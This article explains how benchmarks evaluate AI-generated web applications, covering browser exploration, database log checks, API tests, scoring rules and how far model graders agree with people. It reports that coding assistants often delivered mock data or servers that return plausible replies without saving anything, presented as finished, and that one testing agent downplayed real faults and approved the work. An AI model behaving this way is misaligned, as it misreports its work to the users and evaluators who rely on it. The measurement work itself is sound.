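The testing starts with instrumentation, in which a tool adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript code. A counter goes up each time its statement runs. From the counters, the evaluators compute code coverage, the share of the code that has run at least once:

coverage = statements that have run / all statements

The instrumentation failed for only seven applications, which the agent explored without it.

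The exploring agent has the role of a software tester, with instructions to find out what the application can do and to try boundary cases. It may take up to 100 steps. If three actions in a row cause no new code to run, the harness extracts the code that hasn't run yet, and a separate model turns it into suggestions in plain language. Suppose the booking page contains these lines:

```
if (overlaps(newBooking, existing)) {
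  showError("This room is already booked");
}
```

After the exploring agent has made one ordinary booking, the counter for the error message is still at zero. The second model can read the code and suggest booking a room that is already taken. The exploring agent sees only the suggestion, not the code.

This guidance only works if the feature is in the code. If the assistant never wrote a conflict check, there are no unexecuted lines to notice, and the application could reach 100% coverage without anyone trying to book a room twice.

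A long exploration produces hundreds of page snapshots, many of them nearly identical. Software removes scripts, styling and clock times from each snapshot, then merges the ones that match into a single "state". The states form a graph, in which each user action is an arrow from one state to the next. In the booking system, one arrow might lead from an empty calendar to a calendar with one booking, and another from there to an error message when the user tries to make an overlapping booking. If the second arrow leads instead to a calendar with two overlapping bookings, the graph shows the fault.

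The models score three things separately:

- **Looks**, from up to five screenshots.
- **Usability**, from the full record of the exploration and the graph.
- **Requirements**, by deciding for each criterion on the checklist whether the application meets it.

To assess looks and usability, one model run lists the application's strengths and another lists its defects. A judge checks both lists against the evidence, then scores the application five times. The evaluators discard the highest and lowest scores and average the other three. To check the requirements, an agent searches the record and must cite a step or a page for each verdict. It can't award partial credit, and it may accept a function only if it worked in the running application.

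A conflict check that the assistant left out therefore correctly fails. A check that is in the code but never ran during the exploration also fails. This is the tester's mistake, and coverage guidance is meant to prevent it. Liu and colleagues had the agent explore 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5, both with and without guidance. With guidance, median function coverage, the share of functions that ran at least once, rose from 91.9% to 94.3%. The number of applications with less than 90% coverage fell from 139 to 99, but the number below 70% only fell from 17 to 15. On inspection, most applications in this lowest group had faults that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the first page.

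This is a modest gain, and function coverage is a rather coarse measure. The function that saves a booking counts as covered after the first successful booking, even if the lines that handle a conflict have never run. The article doesn't report how many more of the criteria the guidance let the agent check, which would be more informative.

Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with people's preferences, using 197 pairs of applications, each pair built from the same request. The application that people preferred scored higher in 168 pairs (85.3%). Six annotators had first reviewed the original votes and corrected those they considered careless, so the agreement with raw votes might be lower. Agreement was 73.8% when the two scores were very close. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the only disagreement was over two Sudoku games, where the human vote went to one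 with a polished page that crashed when the player started a game, over a plain-looking one that worked.

All 369 tasks are front-end only, which is the main limitation here. In a full-stack booking system, the conflict check belongs on the server, and counters in the browser's code can't detect whether it runs there. Liu's team expects that the method could be extended to servers. This should be fairly easy for an Express.js server, which also runs JavaScript, but a Rust server would need a different tool.

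The 17 models met between 87.2% and 97.6% of the functional criteria. The lack of a server may help explain these high scores. Claude Opus 4.8, which also explored and judged the applications, scored highest. The overall ranking hardly changed when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, but Gemini used the same exploration records, so Claude may still have benefited from doing the exploration. Tencent's own Hy4 preview came fifth. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Tencent has released neither the requests nor the code.

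In *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent evaluates each page without a checklist. It forms a first impression, explores the page while recording video and sound, and only then scores its function and looks. In a game modelled on Super Mario, the code appeared complete, but the video showed that the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap. A checklist item such as "the character can jump" might have missed this.

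Yang and colleagues found that their method agreed with people in 61.6% of comparisons between pairs of applications. Agreement fell to 40.6% when the agent gave scores at every step rather than at the end, which supports separating exploration from judgment. The 61.6% isn't directly comparable with WebCraftBench's 85.3%, because the applications were different and the raters ranked the work of four models at once. Cookie-Bench also covers only front ends, and it has no list of requirements, so its scores are a weaker guide to completeness. For example, a judge could rate a booking calendar highly for its appearance without checking how it handles conflicting bookings.

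### People voting between two applications

In Code Arena, a person tries two applications that different models built from the same request and picks the better one. Many such votes produce a ranking. Nobody has to write a script or a list, and people can notice things that no evaluator thought of. Yang and colleagues also found in a pilot study that people find it easier to choose between applications than to score them.

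According to Yang and colleagues, one round of ranking takes weeks and a great deal of paid work, so developers can't use it to check every new version of a model. The result is also purely relative, so one of two booking systems will win even if neither prevents double bookings.

A voter who compares two booking systems will probably log in, look at the calendar and make a booking. The voter would have to book the same room twice to discover that one system lacks a conflict check, and the instructions don't ask for that. The difference in design is visible at once. Yang and colleagues suggest that people who rank management systems, which would include booking systems, tolerate missing functions as long as the whole feels coherent.

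The Sudoku vote is an extreme case of this, but it's only one vote, and nobody knows why the voter chose the broken game. People agreed with WebCraftBench on the other 49 pairs with a large difference in score. However, looks make up a third of that score, so the agreement doesn't show whether voters cared more about appearance or function. They often wouldn't have had to choose between the two, because models that produce attractive applications usually produce usable ones. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between looks and usability when they compared the averages of whole models, but only 0.36 when they compared individual applications, so the looks of a single application are a much less reliable sign that it is usable.

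This may be why Code Arena's ranking is close to WebCraftBench's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in September 2026 across the 17 models that both cover. Votes therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to which models are better at front ends. Entertainment was by far the largest category on Tencent's internal copy, with 106 of the 369 requests. If those requests are typical, votes are weaker evidence about business software.

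### When the tester can't find the feature

If a browser agent reports that it couldn't complete the second booking, the application may be broken, or it may have an unusual time picker that people can use and the agent can't. Similarly, a script can fail because a label isn't the one it expects, and an exploring agent can miss a working feature because it never reaches the right page. Evaluators usually record all three as failures, so the application loses points for the tester's mistakes.

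These mistakes can be common. Yang and colleagues traced 79% of install and startup failures among React applications to their own testing system, for example because two applications had tried to use the same network port. The other 21% came from errors in the generated code. Among the simpler single-file pages, all 856 failures were timeouts in the testing system.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a direct test of a testing agent on ten working applications and ten with deliberate faults. The agent got 35 of 40 checks right. Three of the errors came from Playwright commands that matched nothing on the page, and the other two from rejecting a message because its wording differed slightly from what the agent expected. If all five errors occurred in the working applications, the agent wrongly reported a failure in a quarter of its checks there. It passed none of the broken applications,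 but ten are too few to show that it never would.

One precaution is to confirm that the agent can do the task. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) describes WebIGBench, a benchmark in which models generate interactive webpages. It includes only webpages on which its agent completed the full series of actions while the benchmark was being assembled. This rules out tasks the agent cannot do, although a generated page may still have a layout that confuses it. The filter also removes the pages that are hardest to operate, which could make the benchmark easier.

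Sometimes the distinction isn't clear even in principle. If an agent can't find the booking form in 100 steps, some of the office staff may not find it either. An evaluator should then have a person repeat the check to find out whether the feature exists, but might reasonably let the failure stand when testing usability.

With double bookings, the tester can also make the opposite mistake. If the booking form doesn't work at all, no request will go through, including Ana's for 10:30, and a careless test will count this as successful conflict detection. The tester therefore has to confirm that the first booking went through, as in substep 4 above. The tester can also try to book the room from 11:00 to 12:00 afterwards, which the application should accept.

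## Testing the API and the database behind the interface

Ana fills in the form for Room 4, clicks "Book" and sees the message "Room booked". The meeting appears in her calendar, so a browser agent would probably pass the build. Yet the code behind the button might be no more than this:

```
const bookings = [
  { room: "Room 4", start: "09:00", end: "10:00" }
];

function book(room, start, end) {
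  bookings.push({ room, start, end });
  showMessage("Room booked");
}
```

The list at the top is mock data, so the calendar shows a booking that nobody made. The function adds Ana's booking to this list in her browser's memory and sends nothing to a server. Developers often use mock data until a server is ready, but the assistant delivered this version as the finished application.

A tester can catch this fault by reloading the page. *WebRISE* (2026) describes a generated page that lost what the user had created on reload. But mock data can also be on the server. If the Express.js server keeps the same list in its own memory, Ana's booking survives a reload and her colleagues can see it. The booking disappears only when the server restarts, which rarely happens during a browser test.

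### Why the servers were missing

Lu and colleagues tested five existing systems for building websites or writing code, and found that all of them tended to build only the web pages when given just the user's request. The team therefore added instructions to each request to build a server wherever the site needed data that changes, and to use a PostgreSQL database for every data operation. The instructions included the database's address and password, and the rule "No hard-coded or mock data is allowed." Many builds still didn't use the database. In a sample of failed back-end tests, the server gave a plausible reply without reading or saving anything in 34.3% of cases, and the API function didn't exist in 33.3%.

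The feedback these systems use is probably part of the cause. Two of them, WebGen-Agent and TDDev, check their work by having an agent click through the pages, and a page with mock data can pass that check. Lu and colleagues built a rival system, FullStack-Dev, with a tool that starts the server, sends it a request, and returns the reply and any error messages. When they removed this tool, the share of passed back-end tests that lacked the necessary database activity rose from 7% to 19%. Connecting to a database is also easy to get wrong. Faulty database setup caused another 19.7% of the sampled back-end failures, and an assistant that keeps its data in a list avoids that setup.

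### FullStack-Bench: three sets of tests

To detect such builds, Lu and colleagues published FullStack-Bench in February 2026. It reuses the 101 requests and 647 interface checks from their earlier WebGen-Bench and adds 604 back-end tests and 389 database tests, which a language model drafted and people revised.

The interface tests work as they do in WebGen-Bench, with at most 15 interactions per task and a verdict of YES, PARTIAL or NO. Meanwhile, the evaluators collect the database log, a record of the commands that the database received. If Ana's booking goes through properly, the log should contain something like this:

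```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE room_id = 4
  AND start_time < '2026-12-08 11:30'
  AND end_time > '2026-12-08 10:30';
INSERT INTO bookings (room_id, user_id, start_time, end_time)
  VALUES (4, 17, '2026-12-08 10:30', '2026-12-08 11:30');
```

The `SELECT` command looks for a clashing booking, and the `INSERT` command saves the new one. The agent then receives the log and decides whether it contains the operations that the task required. Viewing data requires a `SELECT`, and changing data requires an `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. Tasks that don't need the database, such as opening a menu, pass this check automatically. A YES or PARTIAL counts only if the log also passes:

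accuracy = (N_yes + 0.5 × N_partial) / N_total × 100%

Suppose a build gets six YES, two PARTIAL and two NO verdicts in ten tests. Its accuracy is 70%, counting each PARTIAL as half. If the log for one of the YES verdicts has no `INSERT`, that verdict becomes a NO and the accuracy drops to 60%.

For the back-end tests, the evaluators don't know which addresses the assistant chose, so a second agent reads the code and lists the API's endpoints and the data each one expects. An endpoint is an address plus a request type, such as `POST /api/bookings`. For each test, the agent sends requests to the running server and answers YES or NO based on the replies. If a request fails because the agent misunderstood the API, the agent may reread the code and try again. The database log must again contain the necessary activity.

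For the database tests, software copies the column names and the first five rows of every table. A model then decides whether the tables, alone or together, can provide the data described in the test, such as bookings with a room, a start time and an end time.

### What the log check changed

Lu and colleagues ran all six systems on the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The arrows in the table show how each score changed when a pass also required the right database activity.

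| System | Interface (%) | API (%) | Database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8 → 64.7 | 83.4 → 77.8 | 77.9 |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4 → 56.0 | 67.2 → 39.6 | 62.0 |
| OpenHands | 45.1 → 40.4 | 64.9 → 35.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9 → 36.2 | 59.3 → 25.8 | 68.4 |
| TDDev | 23.3 → 21.8 | 41.2 → 10.8 | 28.5 |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8 → 20.3 | 35.9 → 12.7 | 13.6 |

The interface scores fell only slightly, probably because many of those tests don't need the database. The API scores of the five existing systems fell much further. WebGen-Agent and OpenHands lost more than 40% of their passes, and TDDev lost about three quarters. Before the log check, every system had scored higher on the API than on the interface, so most of these builds had a server that answered requests, but often the server wasn't connected to the database. OpenHands passed 72.5% of the database tests, which suggests that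 its builds often contained suitable tables that the server didn't use.

FullStack-Dev's lead is weaker evidence because its developers also designed the benchmark. They gave FullStack-Dev project templates and told it to test every endpoint and put demonstration data in the database. The other systems received only the added instructions.

Lu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 2,000 records of websites being built directly from users' requests. After training, its API score rose from 45.5% to 50.7% when measured without the log check, but fell from 38.7% to 33.6% when measured with it. Developers who looked only at the server's replies would have concluded that the training had worked.

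Four volunteers with computing-related degrees reviewed 200 verdicts from each set of tests. They judged 90.5% of the interface verdicts, 94.0% of the API verdicts and 97.5% of the database verdicts to be correct. They were asked to judge whether the recorded evidence supported each verdict, regardless of whether the website worked. If an agent overlooked a working feature, the recording might not reveal the mistake. The API agent also ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model that had built the applications, so it could miss the same errors the model had missed while building them.

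### Newer results

The Qwen models date from 2025, and more recent studies report mixed results. Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, had Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf each build five small applications three times. They checked storage by entering data, restarting the application and looking for the data. They found no storage errors in these 45 builds, but an average of 0.67 API errors per build.

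The assistants mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is older than Qwen3-Coder, so better models can't explain this result. The tasks were probably easier, since the prompts listed the required endpoints and fields, and the application could keep its data in a simple file instead of connecting to a separate database server. Whether an assistant uses mock data may therefore depend as much on the task and setup as on the model.

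In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a harness in which one agent builds an application and another tests its interface, API and database. Claude Opus 4.6 used it to build a music studio that runs in the browser. The testing agent rated the back end as good, but it found a "record" button that switched on and off without recording any sound. This is only one application, but it shows that a fairly recent model could still produce a control that doesn't work. The testing agent had needed several rounds of adjustment, because in early runs it found real faults but classed them as unimportant and approved the work.

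### Exact tests against a fixed API description

An evaluator can avoid searching the code for endpoints by specifying them in advance. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns 56 open-source applications into tasks that do this. One is based on Cal.com, an application where users set their availability and take bookings. For each task, the model receives a written specification and an OpenAPI file, which lists every address, field and reply code in a standard machine-readable format. The model must build a Python server and package it so that the evaluators can start it, but it can choose the framework and how to store data.

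The evaluators then run a hidden set of tests, about 140 per task, which send requests and compare the replies with the description. For the booking system, a test could check that a request for an overlapping booking gets the code 409, then fetch the list of bookings to confirm it contains only one. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Even with an exact description, a test can require something that the description doesn't. If a user deletes a booking that doesn't exist, one sensible API reports an error and another reports success. Guo and colleagues began with 7,250 tests and had AI agents look for more in four steps:

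1. One agent writes a new test and runs it on a reference server, which another agent built from the same description.
2. If the server passes, the test is discarded.
3. If the server fails, a reviewing agent checks whether the description really requires the behaviour.
4. If it does, the agent that built the server repairs it, and the test is added once the server passes all the tests again.

The reviewing agent rejected 113 candidate tests when the final set was put together, leaving 640 new ones. These increased the total by only 8.8%, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.9% of tasks solved to 17.9%, and GPT-5.5 from 55.4% to 28.6%, which put GPT-5.5 in the lead. The new tests mostly cover user permissions, input validation, and whether the data stays consistent after a change. In the booking system, such a test might have a colleague try to cancel Ana's meeting when the specification allows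 only Ana to do so.

These tests are harder than average by design, since each one had exposed a fault in an AI-written server. A single failure is also enough to fail a task, so GPT-5.5's 28.6% doesn't mean that most functions in its servers were broken. The drop shows that many servers had passed the original 7,250 tests without meeting the specification.

This method's main advantage is precision. The same server should get the same result each time, and no model has to interpret the replies. Guo and colleagues compare BackendForge with two related benchmarks: BaxBench, where models write standalone servers in various frameworks, and ABC-Bench, where models work on the server code of existing projects.

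Like StaminaBench, BackendForge has the disadvantage that the evaluator has already designed the API. It also has no user interface and covers only Python. Its tests don't check the database, so a server that keeps all its data in memory could pass them. Marceca and colleagues filled some of these gaps by combining scripts for a fixed API with the restart check and manual browser tests.

### Which test catches which fault

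The table applies these methods to five faults in the booking system. "Log check" means the check of database activity during an interface test.

| Fault | Interface test | Log check | API test | Five sample rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings exist only in Ana's browser | Caught after a reload | Caught | Caught | Caught if there is no table |
| Bookings exist only in the server's memory | Caught after a restart | Caught | Missed | Caught if there is no table |
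| Only the browser checks for clashes | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The form sends `start`, the server expects `start_time` | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The server saves the wrong time, but the page shows the right one | Caught after a reload | Probably missed | Caught if the test reads the booking back | Missed |

The third fault is the hardest to notice through the interface. Suppose the page loads all the bookings for Room 4 and compares Ana's times with them in her browser. When she requests 10:30, the page refuses and shows a message, so the browser agent passes the build. The log contains the `SELECT` that loaded the calendar and no `INSERT`, as expected for a refused booking. An API test sends its request directly to the server, which accepts it, leaving two overlapping meetings.

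This can also happen in normal use. If a colleague books the room after Ana opens the calendar, her page may still have the old list of bookings. When she tries to book the same time, her browser finds no clash, and the server saves both bookings.

To detect the last fault in the table, the evaluator has to compare the saved value with what the user entered. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *LiveUIBench*, following individual records as an AI agent, acting as the user, creates, changes and reopens them in the running application. When the agent changes a priority, for example, the evaluators check that the intended record has the requested value, because a confirmation message shows only that the interface responded. *LiveUIBench* also points out that finding data after reopening an application doesn't prove that the data is right. The same check would work for the booking system,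 where the evaluator would look up Ana's booking by its number and compare the room and times with those she entered.

The five sample rows in FullStack-Bench can't replace this check, because the model that reads them isn't given what Ana entered. If the assistant filled the table with ten invented bookings, hers would probably be the eleventh, outside the sample. The model would also miss two overlapping bookings further down the table. And it gets only column names and values, which don't show whether the database has a rule against overlapping bookings, though PostgreSQL can enforce one itself.

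A rule against double booking matters most when two people request Room 4 at the same moment. The server may check both requests before saving either, find the room free each time, and accept both. Tests that send one request after another don't catch this, so the evaluator has to send both at once and then count the rows in `bookings`.

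## How test results become a score, and how far the grader can be trusted

Testing one booking system produces dozens of passes and failures, but ranking models requires a single score for each. Different rules for turning those results into a score can change it by more than ten points for the same applications. Vibe Code Bench is a good case to study because Vals AI has published its scoring formulas, compared its grader with human testers, and graded one set of applications under two sets of rules.

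### From substeps to a percentage

In the version that Tran and colleagues describe, the browser agent's verdicts on the substeps go through three calculations:

a workflow passes if substeps passed / all substeps ≥ 0.9

application score aᵢ = workflows passed / all workflows

benchmark score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₀) / 50

Suppose the booking system has ten workflows, and a build without conflict detection fails only the one for double bookings. The build scores 90%, which lowers the model's benchmark score by 0.2 points because the missing 10 points are averaged over 50 applications. Every application has the same weight, but some have 6 workflows and others 23, so a single workflow can count for between 0.09 and 0.33 points.

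Tran and colleagues also give a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of 50 similar applications:

SE = s / √50

Here s is the standard deviation of the 50 application scores. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score in the study, 61.8%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 52% to 71%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 57.6% and a standard error of 4.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the 4.2-point difference has a standard error of √(4.71² + 4.37²), or 6.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models application by application would be more precise, because both built the same 50.

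Other evaluators give no credit for partly working applications. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on records of real use of app builders, counts only fully correct ones. The build without conflict detection would score 90% with partial credit and zero without it. GPT-5.2 averaged 53.5% on Vibe Code Bench, but only six of its 50 applications, or 12%, passed every workflow. On ViBench, 42% of GPT-5.2's builds were fully correct, though the tasks and tests were different. Before comparing percentages from two benchmarks, a reader needs to know whether they refer to workflows or to whole applications.

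### Nine substeps out of ten, or all ten

Krishnan explains that Vals AI based the 90% bar on how often human testers agreed with one another. If two careful people disagree about one substep in ten, requiring every substep to pass would fail many workflows over a disputed detail. Tran and colleagues also wanted to tolerate minor errors.

The number of substeps that must pass has a large effect on how often a workflow passes. Suppose a workflow has ten substeps, and each passes independently with probability 0.97. The chance that all ten pass is 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%. The chance that exactly nine pass is 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹, or 22.8%. The workflow therefore passes 73.7% of the time if all ten substeps must pass, and 96.5% if nine are enough.

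The 90% bar also allows no failures in a workflow with fewer than ten substeps. The double-booking workflow described earlier has eight, so a single failure would lower its score to 87.5% and it would not pass. If each substep again has a 0.97 probability of passing, a nine-substep workflow would pass 76.0% of the time. Adding an equally difficult tenth substep would raise that to 96.5%, because one failure would then be allowed. Since the workflows average 10.5 substeps, many are probably close to the ten-substep threshold.

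In practice, substeps depend on one another, so a workflow that begins with a broken sign-up form fails under either bar. The choice of bar matters for builds with an isolated fault, which may still be serious. In a ten-substep version of the double-booking workflow, for example, nine substeps might create accounts, rooms and a first booking, and only the last might check that the application refuses the second booking. A build with no conflict check would pass nine substeps, and would therefore pass the workflow under the lower bar.

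### The same applications, graded twice

On 23 November 2026, Vals AI released version 1.1.1 of the benchmark, which ended this allowance, so every substep must now pass, and made three other changes to the grading. Vals AI then regraded the applications that the models had already built for version 1.1, so any change in a score comes from the grading alone. The February update did not allow this comparison because every model had to rebuild its applications.

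| Change in v1.1.1 | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| All substeps must pass, instead of 90% | Down or none |
| A second judge model reviews each failure | Up or none |
| Impossible or ambiguous test steps repaired or removed | Mostly up |
| Newer browser agent on a newer, faster model | Either way |

The second judge looks at the screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's actions, and a failure counts only if this evidence supports it. If the agent reports that the booking form is broken, but the record shows that it clicked the wrong date, the judge can cancel the failure. The judge doesn't review passes, so it can't correct an agent that sees "Room booked" and passes a booking that the server never saved. It also relies on what the agent recorded. If the agent reports that the "Book" button is missing but never opened the page it is on, no screenshot will show the mistake.

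An impossible step fails in every build. Under the old rule, a long enough workflow could pass despite one such step, but under the stricter new rule it would always fail, which made these repairs more important. The newer browser agent could raise or lower scores. It might operate a calendar that its predecessor couldn't, or detect a fault that its predecessor missed.

Vals AI reports that all scores fell and attributes this to the stricter standard. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) list the old scores for two models.

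| Model | v1.1 | v1.1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.35% | 75.30% | −15.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.26% | 78.73% | −11.53 |

These figures show only the net effect of all four changes. If every workflow had ten independent substeps, a score of 90.35% under the old bar would imply a pass rate of about 94.7% per substep. Only about 58% of workflows would then pass all ten, yet Fable 5's score fell only to 75%. Part of the difference is probably due to short workflows, which the new bar doesn't affect, and to faults that make several substeps fail together. The second judge and the repaired tests may explain the rest. Vals AI could isolate the effect of the new bar without new testing by applying it to the old substep verdicts.

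Comparing scores across the two versions can lead to the wrong conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 is 8.2 points ahead of Fable 5 under the same grading, but the 83.5% that puts it first in the new ranking is lower than Fable 5's old score of 90.35%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores doesn't fix this, because one model lost 15 points and the other lost 11.5.

Regrading also reversed the order of the two older models. Fable 5 had led Fable 5.1 by 0.09 points, but afterward it trailed by 3.4 points. The original lead was much smaller than the standard errors of 2.1 and 1.6 points, so the old version hadn't reliably separated the two models. The new gap is larger, but it could still be due to chance.

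Published scores can differ even within one version. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives that model 86.90% in the launch announcement and 81.33% in the results table, without explaining the difference. The announcement also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56.22%, while Tran and colleagues report 51.48%. New builds, new grading or a correction could explain such gaps. A citation therefore needs the score's date as well as the version.

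### How often model graders agree with people

Regrading shows that scores depend on the grader, but it doesn't show which grader is right. To find out how well models match human judgment, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build one application for each of six specifications, producing 18 applications with 1,401 substeps to check.

Two people from a pool of three tested each application by hand. They practised on a sample question first, then carried out every substep in a browser and marked it passed or failed. They couldn't see the code or the browser's error console, and they didn't know which model had built the application or how the other tester had marked it. Four models also graded all 18 applications once, each controlling the same kind of browser agent.

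Agreement is the share of substeps on which two graders gave the same verdict. The human testers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of the substeps they graded in common. The model graders compared with the human testers as follows.

| Model grader | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C | All testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
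| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

Three of the models came fairly close to the human range. Sonnet 4.5, which Vals AI used for the published scores, agreed with tester A almost as often as tester C did.

GPT-5.2 agreed with human testers less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. This suggests a consistent bias, such as failing most substeps that people passed. It may also have stopped early in many workflows, since it cost only about 9 cents per workflow to run, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 was among the best builders in the same study, so evaluators can't assume that a model that builds applications well will also grade them well.

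An 86% agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. Suppose people pass 80 substeps out of 100. One grader wrongly fails 14 of those 80 and gets everything else right, so it reports 66 passes. Another wrongly fails seven and wrongly passes seven others, so it reports 80. Both agree with people 86% of the time, but only the second reports the correct total. To tell them apart, evaluators need separate rates for wrong failures and wrong passes. If they also calculated these rates for each builder, they could check whether a Claude grader is more lenient with applications built by Claude.

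Human testers make mistakes too. Krishnan found that the agent was often more persistent than they were, and correctly passed features that a person had failed to find. Nobody settled the disagreements in the study by Tran and colleagues, so some of the remaining 14% may be human error.

Zhong and colleagues report 99% agreement between their own grader and human experts over 1,082 steps. It is also a model that controls a browser, but it writes short pieces of code and sees the result of each before writing the next, which may be a better method. However, even two people agreed on at most 93.6% of the substeps in Vibe Code Bench, so the 99% probably also reflects clearer test steps or a different way of checking. Many of Zhong's co-authors work at Replit, which sells an app builder, so they have reason to want the grader to be reliable and also to look good.

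### Why one build per task can mislead

Language models don't produce the same application every time, even from the same prompt. One build of the booking system may check for conflicts on the server, and the next may not. The published score normally depends on a single build for each specification.

Tran and colleagues measured this variation with the same three models, again on six specifications. In one part, each model built every application five times, and the grader tested each of the 90 builds once. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 graded 18 builds, one per model and specification, five times each. The table gives the average scores and their standard errors.

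| Model | Five sets of builds | One set, graded five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

Rebuilding an application changed its score much more than regrading the same build. Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the observed variance to differences between builds for Gemini, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are slightly too high because the grader tested each new build only once, so the variation between builds includes some grading noise. Removing that noise would lower the share for Sonnet 4.6 to about 64%.

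Gemini's fixed set scored 37.6%, almost twice its average of 19.4% over five sets. Repeated gradings of that set agreed to within a few points, so the grading was consistent, but the set was far from typical. If the standard errors refer to five rounds, as they appear to, a single Gemini round would usually fall within about 7.8 points (3.47 × √5) of the average. The fixed set is more than twice that far away. A gap this large could be due to chance, though that would be unusual, and the sets may differ in some other way.

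Scores on six applications vary more than scores on the full test set of 50. After scaling the variation down to allow for this, we would expect a model that rebuilt all 50 applications to typically score 3 to 4 points away from its average, and two such runs could easily differ by 5 points. The unexplained differences for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 are about that size, although this doesn't prove that new builds caused them. Tran and colleagues conclude that their ranking is broadly sound and that only close results need caution, which seems fair because the scores ranged from 1% to 62%.

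Building each application several times helps, but less than one might expect. With n applications and k builds of each, the standard error is roughly

SE = √((B² + W²/k) / n)

where B is the spread caused by differences between the applications and W is the spread between builds of the same application. Only W shrinks with more builds. For GPT-5.2, the reported figures imply values of about 29 points for B and 22 for W. Five builds of each of the 50 applications would lower its standard error from 5.1 to about 4.3 points. The same 250 builds spread over 250 different applications would lower it to about 2.3.

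Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind the web framework, gives each model three attempts per task in its own benchmark. It likewise advises readers to treat the results as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise either way, not as 63 independent trials.

Repeated builds are more useful for comparing two models on the same applications, because an unusually hard application lowers both models' scores. They are also the only way to measure how reliably a model builds a particular application. If a model builds one booking system and it lacks a conflict check, we know the model can make that mistake, but not how often it does.

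Cost used to be a major obstacle to this. In 2025, Krishnan put the price of grading at $10 to $20 per application, often more than it cost to build one. Version 1.1.1 cut the grading price to about $2. Grading five builds of each of the 50 applications would now cost about $500, although having Claude Fable 5.2 build them would still cost about $5,500.

### Wrong failures near the top of the scale

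Repeating the grading reveals random errors but not consistent ones. A grader that can't operate a certain kind of date picker will fail a working booking form in all five gradings. Vals AI's February update gave the grading agent new tools for date pickers and made it better at waiting for a page to respond, so date pickers and slow pages had presumably caused wrong failures before.

Let q be the share of workflows that really work, f the share of working workflows that the grader fails, and g the share of broken workflows that it passes. The reported score is then

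reported score = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g

Suppose the grader fails 5% of working workflows (f = 5%) and never passes a broken one (g = 0). A model with half its workflows working would score 47.5%, and about 5% of the failures the grader reports would be wrong. If 98% of its workflows worked, it would score 93.1%, and about 71% of the reported failures would be wrong. A model whose workflows all worked would score 95%.

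If f were the same for every model, the ranking would stay in the right order, with slightly smaller gaps. But one model may often build calendars that the agent struggles to operate, while another builds drop-down menus that it handles easily. Suppose 96% of the first model's workflows work, but the grader wrongly fails 7% of these, while 94% of the second model's work and the grader wrongly fails 3% of those. The first model then scores 89.3% and the second 91.2%, so the worse builder ranks higher. Lower down the scale, where models are often ten or twenty points apart, such errors would rarely change the order.

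Under version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench, the top models' scores were close together, with Fable 5.1 in seventh place at 90.26%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates an error rate of 5% to 10% for that bug-fixing benchmark. A similar error rate in Vibe Code Bench would have been about as large as the gap between the leading models' scores and a perfect score, so the models' order could have depended partly on mistakes in the tests.

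Grader errors matter more under the stricter pass threshold. If the grader wrongly fails one working substep in 200, independently each time, a fully working ten-substep workflow fails 4.9% of the time when all ten substeps must pass, compared with about 0.1% when nine are enough. The second judge in version 1.1.1 is therefore important for making the new threshold usable. Vals AI now uses the same all-or-nothing rule in Vibe Code Bench 1-100, which it describes as a test of whether models can extend a working application over a series of user requests.

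Counting only fully correct applications, as ViBench does, requires an even more accurate grader. If a grader were 99% accurate on each step, and its errors were all independent and all failed steps that work, it would fail a perfect 50-step application about 40% of the time. Real errors are probably less harmful, since some pass steps that should fail and some occur together. Evaluators can check for wrongly failed steps by having a person repeat the failed steps from the highest-scoring builds, which have few failures.

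## How complete the generated applications are, and what is missing from them

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the online ranking for the benchmark by Tran and colleagues with 83.5%, and many other models scored above 70%. The score is the share of an application's workflows that pass every substep, averaged over 50 applications. The same Fable 5.2 applications had scored 93.8% under the old rules, which allowed one failed substep in ten.

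The ranking also lists what each model cost to run and how long it took. The scores below are from 11 November under the old rules. The costs and times still apply because the builds are the same.

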